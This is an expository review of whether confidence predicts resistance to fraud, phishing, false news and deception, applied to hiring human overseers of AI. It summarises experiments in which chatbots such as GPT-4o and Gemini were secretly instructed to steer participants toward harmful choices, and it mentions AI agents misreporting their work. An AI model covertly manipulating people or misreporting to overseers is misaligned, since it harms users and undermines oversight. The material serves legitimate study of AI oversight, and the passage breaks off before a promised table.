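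Researchers seldom question people before a fraud happens because doing so requires a very large sample. Ueno and colleagues put the rate of recorded "special fraud", in which the criminal usually poses as a relative or an official, at 0.032% of older people in Japan in 2020. At that rate, a team would have to question about 156,000 people for 50 of them to become victims in the following year.

### Exposure and unreported fraud

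People also differ in how many scams reach them. AARP, an American organisation for older people, screened more than 9,000 adults about their experience of 26 common scams and questioned some of them at greater length. *A Moment's Notice* (Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues, 2022) reports that victims had encountered 58% more fraud attempts than people who had lost nothing. If two people each fall for one scam in fifty, but one receives 58% more scams, she will fall for 58% more without being any easier to fool.

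If confident people encounter more scams, perhaps because they shop on unfamiliar websites or answer every call, that could explain much of the link between confidence and fraud in the Chicago and Malaysian data. Confidence would then lead people to be defrauded more often without making each attempt more likely to succeed. The result wouldn't carry over to overseers, because their job determines which messages they read.

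One way around this problem is to compare only people whom a fraudster has approached. Ueno and colleagues cite a Japanese police survey about a fraud in which the caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. Of the people who lost money, 95.2% had thought they would not be victims, compared with 85.1% of those who escaped. People without that confidence were about three times as common among those who escaped (14.9%) as among the victims (4.8%).

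That is a weak reason to choose the second, less certain candidate, because the respondents answered after the attempt and, as Ueno and colleagues note, the police survey doesn't show that the difference is statistically significant.

Unreported fraud also distorts the comparison. Hanoch and colleagues cite data suggesting that close to 90% of victims don't report to any agency. Anderson (2021) found in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* that more educated victims were more likely to complain. Researchers who rely on complaints will therefore overestimate how vulnerable educated people are, and probably confident people as well if education raises confidence.

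Surveys reach victims who never complained, but those victims still have to recognise the fraud and admit to it. Someone who is certain that nobody can fool her may blame her loss on bad luck. Suppose 20% of both confident and unconfident people have been victims, but only half of the confident victims report it in a survey, while all of the unconfident victims do. The survey would show rates of 10% for confident people and 20% for unconfident people, so confidence would appear to protect people from fraud.

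### The trouble with overconfidence scores

Researchers often define overconfidence as a self-rating that exceeds a person's skill, and the obvious way to score it is to subtract skill from the self-rating. This score can appear to predict who falls victim to fraud even if the self-ratings contain no information.

In this invented group, self-ratings and skill at resisting fraud both run from 0 to 100. The self-ratings are unrelated to skill. At every level of skill, a third of people rate themselves at 20, a third at 50 and a third at 80.

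| Skill | Self-ratings | Self-rating minus skill | Average overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20, 50, 80 | 0, 30, 60 | 30 |
| 50 | 20, 50, 80 | −30, 0, 30 | 0 |
| 80 | 20, 50, 80 | −60, −30, 0 | −30 |

The least skilled people rated themselves no differently from anyone else. They get the highest overconfidence scores only because the researcher subtracted a lower skill score from their self-rating.

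The size of this effect is easy to work out. Let s be the standard deviation of both skill and self-ratings, and suppose that the two are unrelated. The covariance between overconfidence and skill is then −s², and the standard deviation of overconfidence is s√2. The correlation between overconfidence and skill is therefore:

r = −s² / (s√2 × s) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71

A correlation that strong would look like an important discovery about human nature, but here it follows entirely from the subtraction.

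The same thing happens when researchers use overconfidence to predict who falls for fraud. Suppose skill correlates at −0.30 with falling victim, and self-ratings correlate at 0. Overconfidence will then correlate at 0.30/√2, or about 0.21. A researcher could truthfully report that overconfident people fall victim more often. But an employer who therefore avoided candidates with high self-ratings would gain nothing, because all the predictive power came from skill.

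Gamble and colleagues' overconfidence score has a similar flaw, though it doesn't use subtraction. A participant who answered all nine questions correctly would score 0, however confident she was, and each wrong answer can raise a participant's score. The flaw probably doesn't explain their whole result, since knowledge alone didn't predict fraud and the victims were surer of their wrong answers. The confidence scales in the Malaysian and Kyoto surveys avoid the problem because they don't measure skill.

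A better method is to treat skill and self-rating as separate measures and check whether the self-rating still predicts who is defrauded among people of equal skill. An employer has to test a candidate's skill before calculating her overconfidence, so the self-rating is useful only if it predicts something the test missed.

### A staged scam on 644 older adults

Researchers can deal with several of these problems by staging the fraud themselves, because they choose whom to approach, already have people's questionnaire answers, and can watch what people do. *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) reports a staged scam involving 644 members of the Chicago project that Gamble and colleagues had used. The participants' average age was 85.6.

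The team invented a government agency, the "US Retirement Protection Task Force". In late 2021 the team sent participants letters, and emails if it had their email addresses, about unusual activity on a file that affected their pension and health benefits. A live agent also tried to phone each participant twice and asked those who answered to confirm personal details.

Yu and colleagues sorted the participants into three groups. Most neither answered the phone nor called the agency. Some spoke to the agent but showed scepticism, for example by asking what the agency was or refusing to cooperate, and gave no personal information. The remaining 106 (16.4%) spoke to the agent without scepticism or gave personal information. Nearly three-quarters of them gave information that a criminal could have used.

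| | No contact | Sceptical | Not sceptical, or gave information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 441 | 97 | 106 |
| Scam awareness score, 1 to 7 (higher means less aware) | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.55 |
| Financial literacy, % correct | 74.7 | 80.0 | 72.8 |
| Average years of education | 16.0 | 15.7 | 16.4 |
| Reported an earlier fraud | 8.5% | 12.6% | 6.7% |

The 16.4% figure understates how well the scam worked on the people it reached. Only 203 participants spoke to the agent, and 52% of them ended up in the last group. The 52% is more relevant to overseers, who can't avoid a system's messages the way participants could avoid a phone call. But it isn't an estimate of how many overseers would give in, because the participants were far older than most overseers and the agent used none of fraudsters' high-pressure tactics.

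Education did not differ significantly between the groups, but financial literacy did, and the sceptical group scored highest. Scam awareness also differed and was lowest among the people who fell for the scam. They scored only about 0.3 points below the sceptical group, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who fell for the scam would have scored lower than a randomly chosen sceptical person about 61% of the time.

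Having reported an earlier fraud was not significantly associated with how people responded to the staged scam. Among those who spoke to the agent, 7 of the 19 who had reported a fraud (37%) fell for the scam, compared with about 54% of the others. Nineteen people are too few to show that victims learn from experience. Still, those who had reported a fraud were no more vulnerable to the staged scam, which casts some doubt on the earlier study of overconfidence, because Gamble and colleagues used reported fraud in the same project to measure vulnerability.

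The agent made no honest calls for comparison, so the experiment can't distinguish sensitivity from a general lean towards suspicion.

### What the scam awareness questionnaire asks

The scam awareness score appears to come from a short questionnaire that the Chicago project has used for years. Gamble and colleagues print a version of it in an appendix. People rate how strongly they agree that they answer the phone whenever it rings, have difficulty ending a call, and usually listen to what telemarketers have to say. Two more statements cover knowledge about scams, namely that something that sounds too good to be true usually is, and that con artists often target people over 65.

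None of these statements measures how hard people think they are to deceive. The closest is about difficulty ending a call, but people can remember their own phone habits, much as Pronin and colleagues argue that they notice their procrastination. The staged scam therefore supports asking about habits and knowledge, but it didn't test self-rated resistance.

According to *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons*, the designers also drew on AARP's findings about known fraud victims and on a risk questionnaire from FINRA, which regulates American brokers, when they chose the statements. People's answers to the different statements agree only moderately, with an internal consistency of 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is not surprising, since someone who knows a lot about con artists may still answer every phone call.

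Some of the statements may predict exposure to the scam more than resistance to it, since people who always answer the phone were more likely to speak to the agent. But exposure can't be the whole explanation, because the sceptical people and those who fell for the scam had all spoken to the agent, and their awareness scores still differed.

Habits can also differ between groups for reasons unrelated to how well people resist manipulation. *Susceptibility to Scams in Older Black and White Adults* compared 296 people from each group and found that the Black participants were less inclined to answer the phone whenever it rang. An employer who scored candidates on a habit would need to check that it predicts job performance and doesn't merely favour one group.

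For overseers, equivalent questions might be how often they approve a request without opening the log, whether they find it hard to refuse a system that repeats a request, and whether they know that an AI agent can misreport what it has done. Candidates could still give the answers they think an employer wants, but the employer could check some of these reported habits against records of their past work. The knowledge questions might be less useful, since in the Malaysian survey by Balakrishnan and colleagues, people who said they knew about online dangers were not significantly less likely to have been victims.

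## Whether confidence tracks skill at spotting deception

Fraudsters choose whom to approach, so researchers who study victims often can't tell whether confident people are easier to fool or just hear from more fraudsters. In an experiment, everyone can judge the same mix of deceptive and honest messages. Researchers can then compare each person's confidence with how many deceptions they catch and how many honest messages they wrongly reject.

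### Forty emails and two kinds of confidence

Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, measured two kinds of confidence in 150 psychology students in Sydney. The students first rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that they could detect phishing emails. They then sorted 40 emails, half of them phishing, on behalf of an imaginary PhD student. For each email, they chose to keep it, trash it or seek more information, and rated their confidence in that decision from 0 to 100.

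The rating students gave before the task is close to self-rated resistance, and the ratings they gave during it measure judgement confidence. The earlier rating had a correlation of 0.16 with accuracy on phishing emails, which was statistically significant, and 0.08 with accuracy on genuine ones, which was not. Confidence during the task had correlations of 0.24 and 0.23, both significant. An employer who picked whichever of two students had the higher rating before the task would get the better phishing detector about 55% of the time. Using confidence during the task would raise that to about 58%.

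Accuracy on phishing emails alone is a poor measure of skill, because a student who trashed every email would score 100%. Students who did better on phishing emails tended to do worse on genuine ones (a correlation of −0.29), so some of them were probably just more suspicious. Adding the two scores together largely cancels out the effect of general suspicion. The correlations and standard deviations published by Kleitman and colleagues imply that the combined score would correlate at about 0.20 with the rating students gave beforehand and about 0.24 with their average confidence during the task. With only 150 students, that difference is too small to mean much.

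The difference is clearer in the regression analyses, which estimate what each measure adds once the others are known. After Kleitman and colleagues controlled for intelligence, knowledge of phishing and a few other characteristics, confidence during the task still predicted accuracy on phishing emails, with a standardised coefficient of 0.21. The coefficient for students' self-ratings before the task was −0.01. Students who thought they were good at detecting phishing tended to know more about it, but their self-ratings added nothing to the prediction of accuracy once that knowledge was measured directly.

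For the direct measure, students wrote a definition of phishing, which three assistants scored from 0 to 3. The scores correlated at 0.32 with accuracy on phishing emails, twice the figure for the self-rating. An employer might learn more by asking a candidate to explain how an AI system could manipulate her than by asking whether one could. The students also saw a correct definition before they rated themselves, so they had a chance to notice what they didn't know. An interview candidate gets no such hint, so her self-rating may be less accurate than theirs.

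Students who rated themselves more highly chose to seek more information slightly more often, with a correlation of 0.20. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion from fraud research that confident people become less vigilant.

### Self-ratings and false news

*Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility* (Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues, 2021) reports two large surveys in which Americans judged the accuracy of headlines shown as they would appear on Facebook. Participants also rated their ability to recognise made-up news relative to other Americans. About 90% rated themselves above average, and participants overestimated their rank by 22 percentiles on average.

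The self-ratings barely put people in the right order, so they would be little help to an employer even after allowing for the overrating. The correlation between self-rating and performance was 0.08 in one survey and 0.10 in the other. On average, the worst-performing quarter put themselves at the 63rd or 64th percentile and the best-performing quarter at the 74th. That rise looks steep for such small correlations, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger. Even so, someone who claimed to be better than 70% of people could easily have belonged to either group.

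Lyons and colleagues also link overconfidence to visiting untrustworthy websites and being willing to share false stories. Their main measure subtracts performance from self-rating, which has the flaw described in the section on fraud. But a second analysis that controlled for ability still found a link.

A much larger study offers more support for self-ratings. Yara Kyrychenko, Hyunjin Koo and colleagues analysed results from 66,242 people in 24 countries who took the Misinformation Susceptibility Test, according to Dolan (2025), *Gen Z and conservatives show higher misinformation susceptibility, large-scale study finds*. The test has 20 headlines, half of them real and half AI-written fakes. Its developers tried it out on more than 8,000 people, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test*. Participants in the larger study rated their ability to tell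 real news from fake on a five-point scale. Those who rated themselves higher generally did better, with the highest scores among people who answered "very good" and the lowest among people who answered "very poor".

An employer therefore has no reason to assume that a confident candidate is worse than an unconfident one. But the self-ratings were more informative for some groups than for others. They had little or no relation to performance among people who called themselves extremely conservative. Women judged themselves more accurately than men, and Generation Z judged themselves more accurately than older generations, despite scoring lowest. People with degrees judged themselves slightly less accurately than people who had not gone beyond high school, which matters because many overseers will have degrees.

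Dolan doesn't give a correlation, so "did better" could describe a strong relationship or a very weak one. In a sample of 66,242, even a correlation of 0.01 would be statistically significant. The small correlations that Lyons and colleagues found were also positive, so the two results may be consistent. Participants in the larger study had also chosen to test themselves on a website, and people who do that may be unusually interested in how good they are.

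*Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate* (Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues, 2026) compared general confidence with confidence in specific judgements. The 503 participants first guessed what six blurred pictures showed, then estimated how many they had got right. The pictures were so hard to identify that these estimates were unrelated to the real scores, so they measured confidence independently of skill. Participants then judged 20 headlines, half of them true, and rated their confidence in each judgement.

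People with more general confidence were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, yet participants did better on the judgements they felt surer of. In a repeat with 498 people, participants again did better on the judgements they felt surer of, but general confidence was not significantly related to performance. General confidence was measured by having people guess at blurred pictures, which is very different from rating one's own resistance. When Banerjee and colleagues instead used the self-rating questions from Lyons and colleagues, the result was in the same direction and narrowly missed statistical significance.

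These studies are compatible if the relationship between general confidence and skill is weak, usually positive, and absent or reversed in some groups. An employer can't tell from candidates' self-ratings which kind of group they belong to.

### Confident people and confident answers

The figure for lie detection is lower still. *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) combined 18 samples in which people judged whether someone was lying and rated their confidence. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04, not significantly different from zero. Confident judges were more inclined to believe what they heard, whether or not it was true. Judges who had a closer relationship with the speaker were also more confident. An overseer who works with the same AI system every day might likewise become more confident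 in her judgements without becoming more accurate.

The figure is low partly because most people are bad at detecting lies. In *Accuracy of deception judgments*, a later meta-analysis, people were correct about 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If hardly anyone has much skill, differences in confidence can't reflect large differences in skill.

*Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions* makes a different objection, to the usual practice of correlating each judge's average confidence with the share of answers that judge got right. That correlation shows whether confident people are more accurate, but not whether people are more accurate when they feel confident. The paper instead grouped decisions by confidence and found that high-confidence decisions were more accurate than low-confidence ones.

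Both findings can be true of the same people. In this invented example, the two candidates from the opening section each judge 100 messages.

| | 50 answers given with more confidence | 50 answers given with less confidence | Average confidence | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate who says nobody can talk her round | 95% sure, 35 right | 75% sure, 25 right | 85% | 60 |
| Candidate who is unsure | 75% sure, 45 right | 55% sure, 30 right | 65% | 75 |

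Two candidates for an overseer's job can each be right more often when they feel surer, even if the one who is more confident on average is worse at spotting deception. An employer choosing between them needs to know whether more confident people are more accurate, which is what DePaulo and colleagues examined. Comparing one person's more and less confident answers is useful after hiring, for instance to decide which of that person's approvals a colleague should check.

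Confidence is more strongly correlated with accuracy in other tasks than in lie detection. *Across-subject correlation between confidence and accuracy* (Jin, Verhaeghen and Rahnev, 2022) analysed 213 datasets from 9,132 people, mostly from laboratory tests of memory and perception. The correlation between people's average confidence and average accuracy was 0.22 overall, 0.35 for memory and 0.13 for perception. The students who sorted emails in Sydney were therefore fairly typical in this respect.

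### Why confidence in one answer can be informative

An overseer rates her general resistance to manipulation before she sees a particular message, so the rating can't reflect anything in that message. Once she reads it, she may notice an odd deadline, a missing log or unexpected flattery. If these cues are strong, she will feel surer that the message is manipulative, and she is more likely to be right.

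Signal detection theory gives a formula for this. Suppose that honest and manipulative messages are equally common and that each message gives the overseer some amount of evidence of manipulation. For each type of message the evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average for manipulative messages is higher by d′, her sensitivity. She flags every message above the midpoint between the two averages. If a message lies a distance t from that midpoint, the probability that she has judged it correctly is:

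P = 1/(1 + e^(−d′t))

An overseer with a d′ of 1 has a 50% chance of being right about a message at the midpoint, 73% at a distance of 1 and 88% at a distance of 2. If her confidence rises with that distance, it is a useful guide to which of her answers to trust. With a d′ of 0, she has a 50% chance of being right at every distance, so her confidence can't show which answers are more likely to be right.

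The formula assumes that the cues point to the right answer, but a manipulator will try to make them misleading. Koriat (2018) reports 16 experiments with two-choice questions. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy on questions that most people got right, but with lower accuracy on questions that most people got wrong. A skilfully manipulative message is designed to be one that most people get wrong, so an overseer's certainty that it is honest may be no reassurance.

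Canfield and colleagues (2016) found in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* that people's decisions about phishing depended on their confidence as well as on their detection ability and response bias. Across that work and a follow-up, 250 people who checked a fictional office worker's inbox were 85% confident on average and right 67% of the time. Their confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well for genuine emails, but when they were 90 to 99% sure of their answer about a phishing email, they were right only 56% of the time. Some phishing emails fooled most participants without lowering their confidence.

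Participants in the follow-up had also let the researchers monitor their home computers. Those whose confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones were less likely to have malicious files, with a correlation of −0.27. This is rare evidence from outside the laboratory, but only 9 of the 93 people in the analysis had no malicious files, so different findings on a few computers could have changed the result.

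*Metacognition biases information seeking in assessing ambiguous news* found that confidence did not reliably predict accuracy even when headlines were merely unclear. People's confidence did influence whether they wanted more information, so misplaced confidence could affect whether an overseer opens the log.

### How well people know their other abilities

A correlation of 0.1 or 0.2 is below the average for other skills. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined many meta-analyses that compared people's self-ratings with their performance. The average correlation was 0.29, and individual meta-analyses ranged from 0.09 to 0.63. The data covered more than 330,000 people, according to Iowa State University (2014). A separate meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, found a similar average of 0.32.

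When confidence and performance correlate at 0.29, the more confident of two people performs better about 59% of the time. People therefore have only modest knowledge of their own abilities in general, and they rate their skill at spotting false news and phishing even less accurately. The correlations from Lyons and colleagues are near the bottom of the range.

Zell and Krizan found that self-ratings were more accurate for specific skills and for tasks that were familiar, simple and objectively scored. "I am hard to manipulate" is a broad claim about an unfamiliar, complicated task. An employer would probably get a more accurate answer by asking something narrower, such as how well a candidate can tell from a log whether an AI agent has done what it reports.

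Feedback probably explains part of the pattern. The Association for Psychological Science's *You're Not Always as Capable as You Think* reports that people judged their language ability quite accurately and their non-verbal skills least accurately. It notes that when someone speaks a foreign language, the listener either understands or doesn't, whereas people seldom get comments on their non-verbal skills.

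Overseers could learn a good deal from feedback about their false alarms but almost nothing about the manipulation they miss. If an overseer wrongly refuses an honest request, somebody will probably complain that the work has stopped, but if she approves a manipulative one, the harm may surface months later or never, and she may not connect it with her decision.

Feedback can correct confidence in a particular judgement more easily than a general self-rating. An overseer who was 90% sure that a request was honest, and then learns that it wasn't, knows which judgement was wrong. But if she believes that "nobody can talk me round", she can treat any single mistake as an exception. Even so, feedback may not make confidence a better way to choose between people. In the data that Jin and colleagues analysed, the correlation between average confidence and average accuracy was not significantly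 stronger in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they were right.

### When nobody announces the deception

Deception is easier to spot in a test than at work because the test tells people to look for it. The students in Sydney read a definition of phishing before they started, and half of their emails were phishing, compared with less than 1% in most real inboxes. *Accuracy of deception judgments* also reports that people tend to regard the person they are dealing with as honest. An overseer who assumes that a system is honest has little reason to weigh the cues in its messages.

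The effect on performance can be large even if the overseer's sensitivity stays the same. In the invented results in the opening section, the unsure candidate flagged 70% of manipulative messages and 20% of honest ones. Suppose that at work, where he expects honesty, he needs one standard deviation more evidence before he flags anything. He would flag only about 32% of manipulative messages and 3% of honest ones. His d′ would still be 1.37, but the share of manipulative messages he misses would more than double, from 30% in the test to about 68% at work.

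An overseer has to act on messages as well as classify them. Canfield and colleagues found that people performed differently when evaluating an email than when deciding how to respond to it. Someone deciding whether to approve a restart is thinking about the server and may never ask why the system requested the restart. An AI system in conversation can also adapt its argument to the overseer's objections, which an email or a headline can't do.

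These experiments therefore measure how well people recognise deception once they are looking for it. A candidate who says she is hard to manipulate is also claiming she would know when to look, and these correlations don't test that claim.

### The correlations side by side

Every row of this table compares people with one another, as an employer would. Where the measure is judgement confidence, the figure uses each person's average over many answers.

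| Study | Kind of confidence | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleitman and colleagues | General self-rating before the task | Accuracy on phishing emails | 0.16 |
| Kleitman and colleagues | General self-rating before the task | Accuracy on genuine emails | 0.08 |
| Kleitman and colleagues | Judgement confidence | Accuracy on phishing emails | 0.24 |
| Kleitman and colleagues | Judgement confidence | Accuracy on genuine emails | 0.23 |
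| Lyons and colleagues | Self-rating compared with other Americans | Telling true headlines from false ones | 0.08 and 0.10 |
| Kyrychenko, Koo and colleagues, as reported by Dolan | General self-rating | Misinformation Susceptibility Test score | Positive, size not given |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Estimated score on an unrelated picture test | Telling true headlines from false ones | Negative in one sample, not significant in the other (no correlation given) |
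| DePaulo and colleagues | Judgement confidence | Telling lies from truths | 0.04 |
| Jin and colleagues | Judgement confidence | Accuracy in laboratory tasks, mostly memory and perception | 0.22 |
| Zell and Krizan | Self-rated ability | Performance across many skills | 0.29 |

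## Confidence and awareness in experiments with manipulative AI

Several teams have had people talk to chatbots secretly instructed to influence them. Some also recorded how confident people felt, or whether they noticed the influence. These experiments are more relevant than phishing tests to the employer's question about the two candidates, because a chatbot can respond to objections.

### A trial with three assistants

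Sabour and colleagues recruited 233 people through the social media platform WeChat and the crowdsourcing site Prolific. About half made financial choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy. The others chose how to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Participants worked through three scenarios, each with a request from an imaginary user and four options. One option suited the user best and the other three were harmful, like a cheap tracker whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the user's budget. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

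All the assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had the participant's scores on a personality test. A neutral assistant was instructed to act in the user's interest. A manipulative assistant had one of the harmful options as a hidden target. It was told it would earn 100 points if the participant ended up preferring the target, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the best one. A second manipulative assistant had the same target and scoring, plus a list of tactics from the psychological literature.

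| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative, with list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Financial: kept the best option | 16.7% | 9.6% | 11.4% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
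| Emotional: kept the best option | 37.6% | 25.2% | 26.8% |

Manipulation roughly doubled the rate of harmful moves in financial choices, to 61%, and tripled it in emotional ones. Giving the model a list of tactics made no measurable difference, perhaps because it already knew them. More than a quarter of financial choices got worse even with the neutral assistant, so the increase of about 30 percentage points is a better measure of manipulation's effect than the 61% rate.

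### Whether confident participants held firm

Before each conversation, participants rated their confidence on a ten-point scale, along with the options and their familiarity with the topic. The confidence rating measured judgement confidence. A participant who gave herself a 9 was presumably sure which tracker suited the user, but may never have considered whether a chatbot could mislead her.

Sabour and colleagues scored each harmful move as −1, each beneficial move as 1 and no change as 0, then used a regression to see which characteristics predicted the score. Each extra point of confidence was associated with a score 0.01 higher in financial choices (p = 0.52) and 0.02 lower in emotional ones (p = 0.41), neither of which is distinguishable from zero. By comparison, talking to the manipulative assistant instead of the neutral one lowered the score by 0.59 in financial choices and 0.45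 in emotional ones.

The study could still have missed a modest relationship. Based on the standard errors, the true difference between two people three points apart in confidence could be from about −0.09 to 0.15 in financial choices and about −0.24 to 0.12 in emotional ones.

The regression also combines participants who were talking to a manipulator with participants who were getting honest help, and it doesn't test whether confidence mattered more in one group than in the other. People who don't change their minds are protected from a manipulator, but they also miss the benefit of honest advice. Suppose very confident people changed their minds half as often as everyone else, whichever assistant they had. In the emotional scenarios, this would raise the average score by about 0.15 among manipulated participants and lower it by about 0.08 among the rest. The regression would show a benefit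 of only about 0.07, half the benefit against manipulation.

Before using the assistant, participants also completed a questionnaire about their susceptibility to social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access). It included scores for trust, obedience and reactance (the tendency to push back against pressure). These scores are the trial's closest measure of self-rated resistance. None of the three predicted the outcome, and the p-values for reactance were 0.93 and 0.61. This result has the same weakness as the confidence result. In addition, someone who resents open pressure may not notice covert pressure.

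Lower self-esteem predicted harmful moves in financial choices (p = 0.03) but not in emotional ones (p = 0.40). The financial result could mean that low confidence is itself a risk, but it could also be due to chance. The two regressions estimated 54 coefficients besides those for the assistants, so two or three would probably have reached p < 0.05 by chance. Only two did: self-esteem and a measure of how strongly people feel bound by social obligations.

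### Being sure and being right

Judgement confidence mattered more in the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false.

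When the model disagreed with a participant, each extra ten points of the participant's confidence reduced the odds of persuasion by about 18%. But confidence protected people mainly when their first answer was right. Jones and colleagues estimate that the model would talk people out of a correct answer 82% of the time if they were 50% sure of it, and 60% of the time if they were 90% sure. For people who started with a wrong answer, the model's success rate fell only from 83% to 77% over the same range of confidence, and that drop was not statistically significant.

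This is close to what an employer would want from an overseer, who should keep correct judgements and give up mistaken ones. The level of protection is much less encouraging, since people who were right and 90% sure still gave in more than half the time.

In the third experiment, the final conversation was always about a question that the participant had answered correctly and with the most confidence. The model argued for the wrong answer and succeeded in 42% of these conversations. Experience helped only the participants who got feedback. Among those whose assistant had argued for the wrong answer every time, 21% gave in if they had seen the correct answer after each earlier conversation, compared with 48% if they hadn't. Overseers seldom learn about the manipulation they miss, so they are probably more like the participants without feedback.

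The results differ from those of Sabour and colleagues, perhaps because the questions had correct answers, so confidence could reflect knowledge. Choosing a tracker for an imaginary user depends less on knowledge. As with lie detection, though, an employer can't use a result about confident answers to decide whether to choose a confident person.

### Questionnaires about persuadability

In three of the experiments, participants filled in the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, a questionnaire about ten characteristics that earlier research had linked to being easily persuaded. Within each experiment, the scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to the outcomes of the conversations. When Jones and colleagues combined the experiments, they found a clear but small relationship. The model's success rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in participants'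 measured susceptibility.

Most of that came from need for cognition, which is how much a person likes to think hard. An employer might therefore learn more by asking a candidate whether she enjoys working through difficult problems than by asking whether anyone can fool her. But the participants answered the questionnaire at the end of the experiment, whereas a candidate would answer without having been through one. Participants who had just been talked into several wrong answers, and in some groups had seen that they were wrong, may have rated themselves more persuadable for that reason.

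*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI advice adapted to the individual, did find that a self-rating tracked behaviour. Participants who rated their own expertise lower were more susceptible to the AI's recommendations, and they also reported being influenced more. Expertise in a subject is a specific skill, and Zell and Krizan found that people judge specific skills more accurately.

Self-reports can also miss a real change in resistance. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants role-played a language model in training, and AI persuasion afterwards worked less well on them. Their self-reported AI literacy and trust in AI did not account for the improvement. The exercise reduced persuasion in both ethical and unethical scenarios, so it may have made people more suspicious in general, although there were also signs that they had become better at telling the two kinds of scenario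 apart.

### Noticing the influence

In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, few participants seem to have noticed the manipulation. Between 76% and 87% of those in the manipulated groups called their assistant helpful, compared with 87% and 97.5% in the neutral groups.

The researchers didn't ask directly about hidden motives, but some participants mentioned them when describing their impressions. In the financial scenarios, 5 of the 38 people with the plain manipulative assistant did so, as did 11 of the 38 whose assistant had a list of tactics. The group with more suspicious participants did not resist more, since both assistants produced harmful moves in about 60% of cases. However, the difference between 5 and 11 was not statistically significant, and this comparison is between whole groups. The paper doesn't report whether the suspicious participants themselves made better choices.

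Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, did make that comparison. Without mentioning bias, they gave 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 that had a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no deliberate slant. Participants discussed two little-known political topics with the chatbot. They also acted as a city's mayor, dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and could revise their budget after the chatbot commented on it.

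The slanted chatbots swayed people even against their own politics. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5.

Afterwards, 54% of those who had used a slanted chatbot said that it was probably or definitely biased. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between how much the chatbots influenced these people and how much they influenced those who had missed the bias. On this evidence, an overseer who can see that a system is pushing her towards approval may still move in that direction.

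The evidence is not conclusive, because only about 100 people noticed the bias and the study could easily have missed a real difference. The timing of the question also makes the comparison hard to interpret. People the chatbot had persuaded would probably think it fair, which should make noticing the bias look protective even if it had no effect. But people who had asked the chatbot more questions would have seen more evidence of bias and also heard more of its arguments, which could hide a real benefit of noticing.

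*Annie, Are You Okay?* also found that people who recognised the influence still changed their rankings. The study distinguishes scepticism from behavioural resistance, since a person can distrust AI in general but lack the knowledge to reject a particular recommendation. An overseer who doubts the system but can't say what is wrong with its argument may struggle to justify a refusal.

### AI knowledge and advance warnings

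Fisher and colleagues also asked participants whether they knew more or less about AI than the general population, and reported that those who claimed to know more were slightly less affected. The evidence for this is weak, because the only clearly significant result was for Democrats discussing topics that conservatives usually favour, and two results in the budget task were borderline.

The analysis may not have tested whether AI knowledge protects people from a chatbot's influence. The paper describes AI knowledge as a control variable in a regression on how far people's opinions moved left or right. If it was used that way, the result would mean that Democrats who claimed more knowledge moved further left whichever chatbot they had. That would look like resistance in those who had the conservative chatbot, but it would also mean that the liberal chatbot's users followed it further. Fisher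 and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis for later work.

Warnings have stronger support because researchers can assign them at random. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies with a total of 3,208 people. Some first read a general warning that a language model can be instructed to persuade and may give biased or selective information. A model that then tried to change their political views persuaded them less than it persuaded people who had read no warning. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) likewise found that a model became less persuasive when researchers led people to see it as politically biased.

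These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that noticing bias made no difference. A warning comes before the argument, while a participant who notices the bias halfway through has already absorbed part of the argument. The content of the warning may also matter, because knowing where an argument came from doesn't tell an overseer which facts it leaves out. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites experiments in which people learned that a message was AI-generated, or that a model had tailored it to their personality, and the message still influenced them.

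An employer hiring overseers can give everyone the same one-paragraph warning that AI systems can be manipulative. If a candidate's only advantage is that she already knows this, a less confident candidate could catch up by reading the warning.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

The studies by Akbulut and colleagues are much larger, with 10,101 crowd workers in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Separate groups considered public policy, investments or health supplements. One version of Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive, and another had explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques. The control group read slanted information cards.

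The table shows how often participants who initially disagreed with the model or the cards ended up on the other side of the midpoint. The percentages come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

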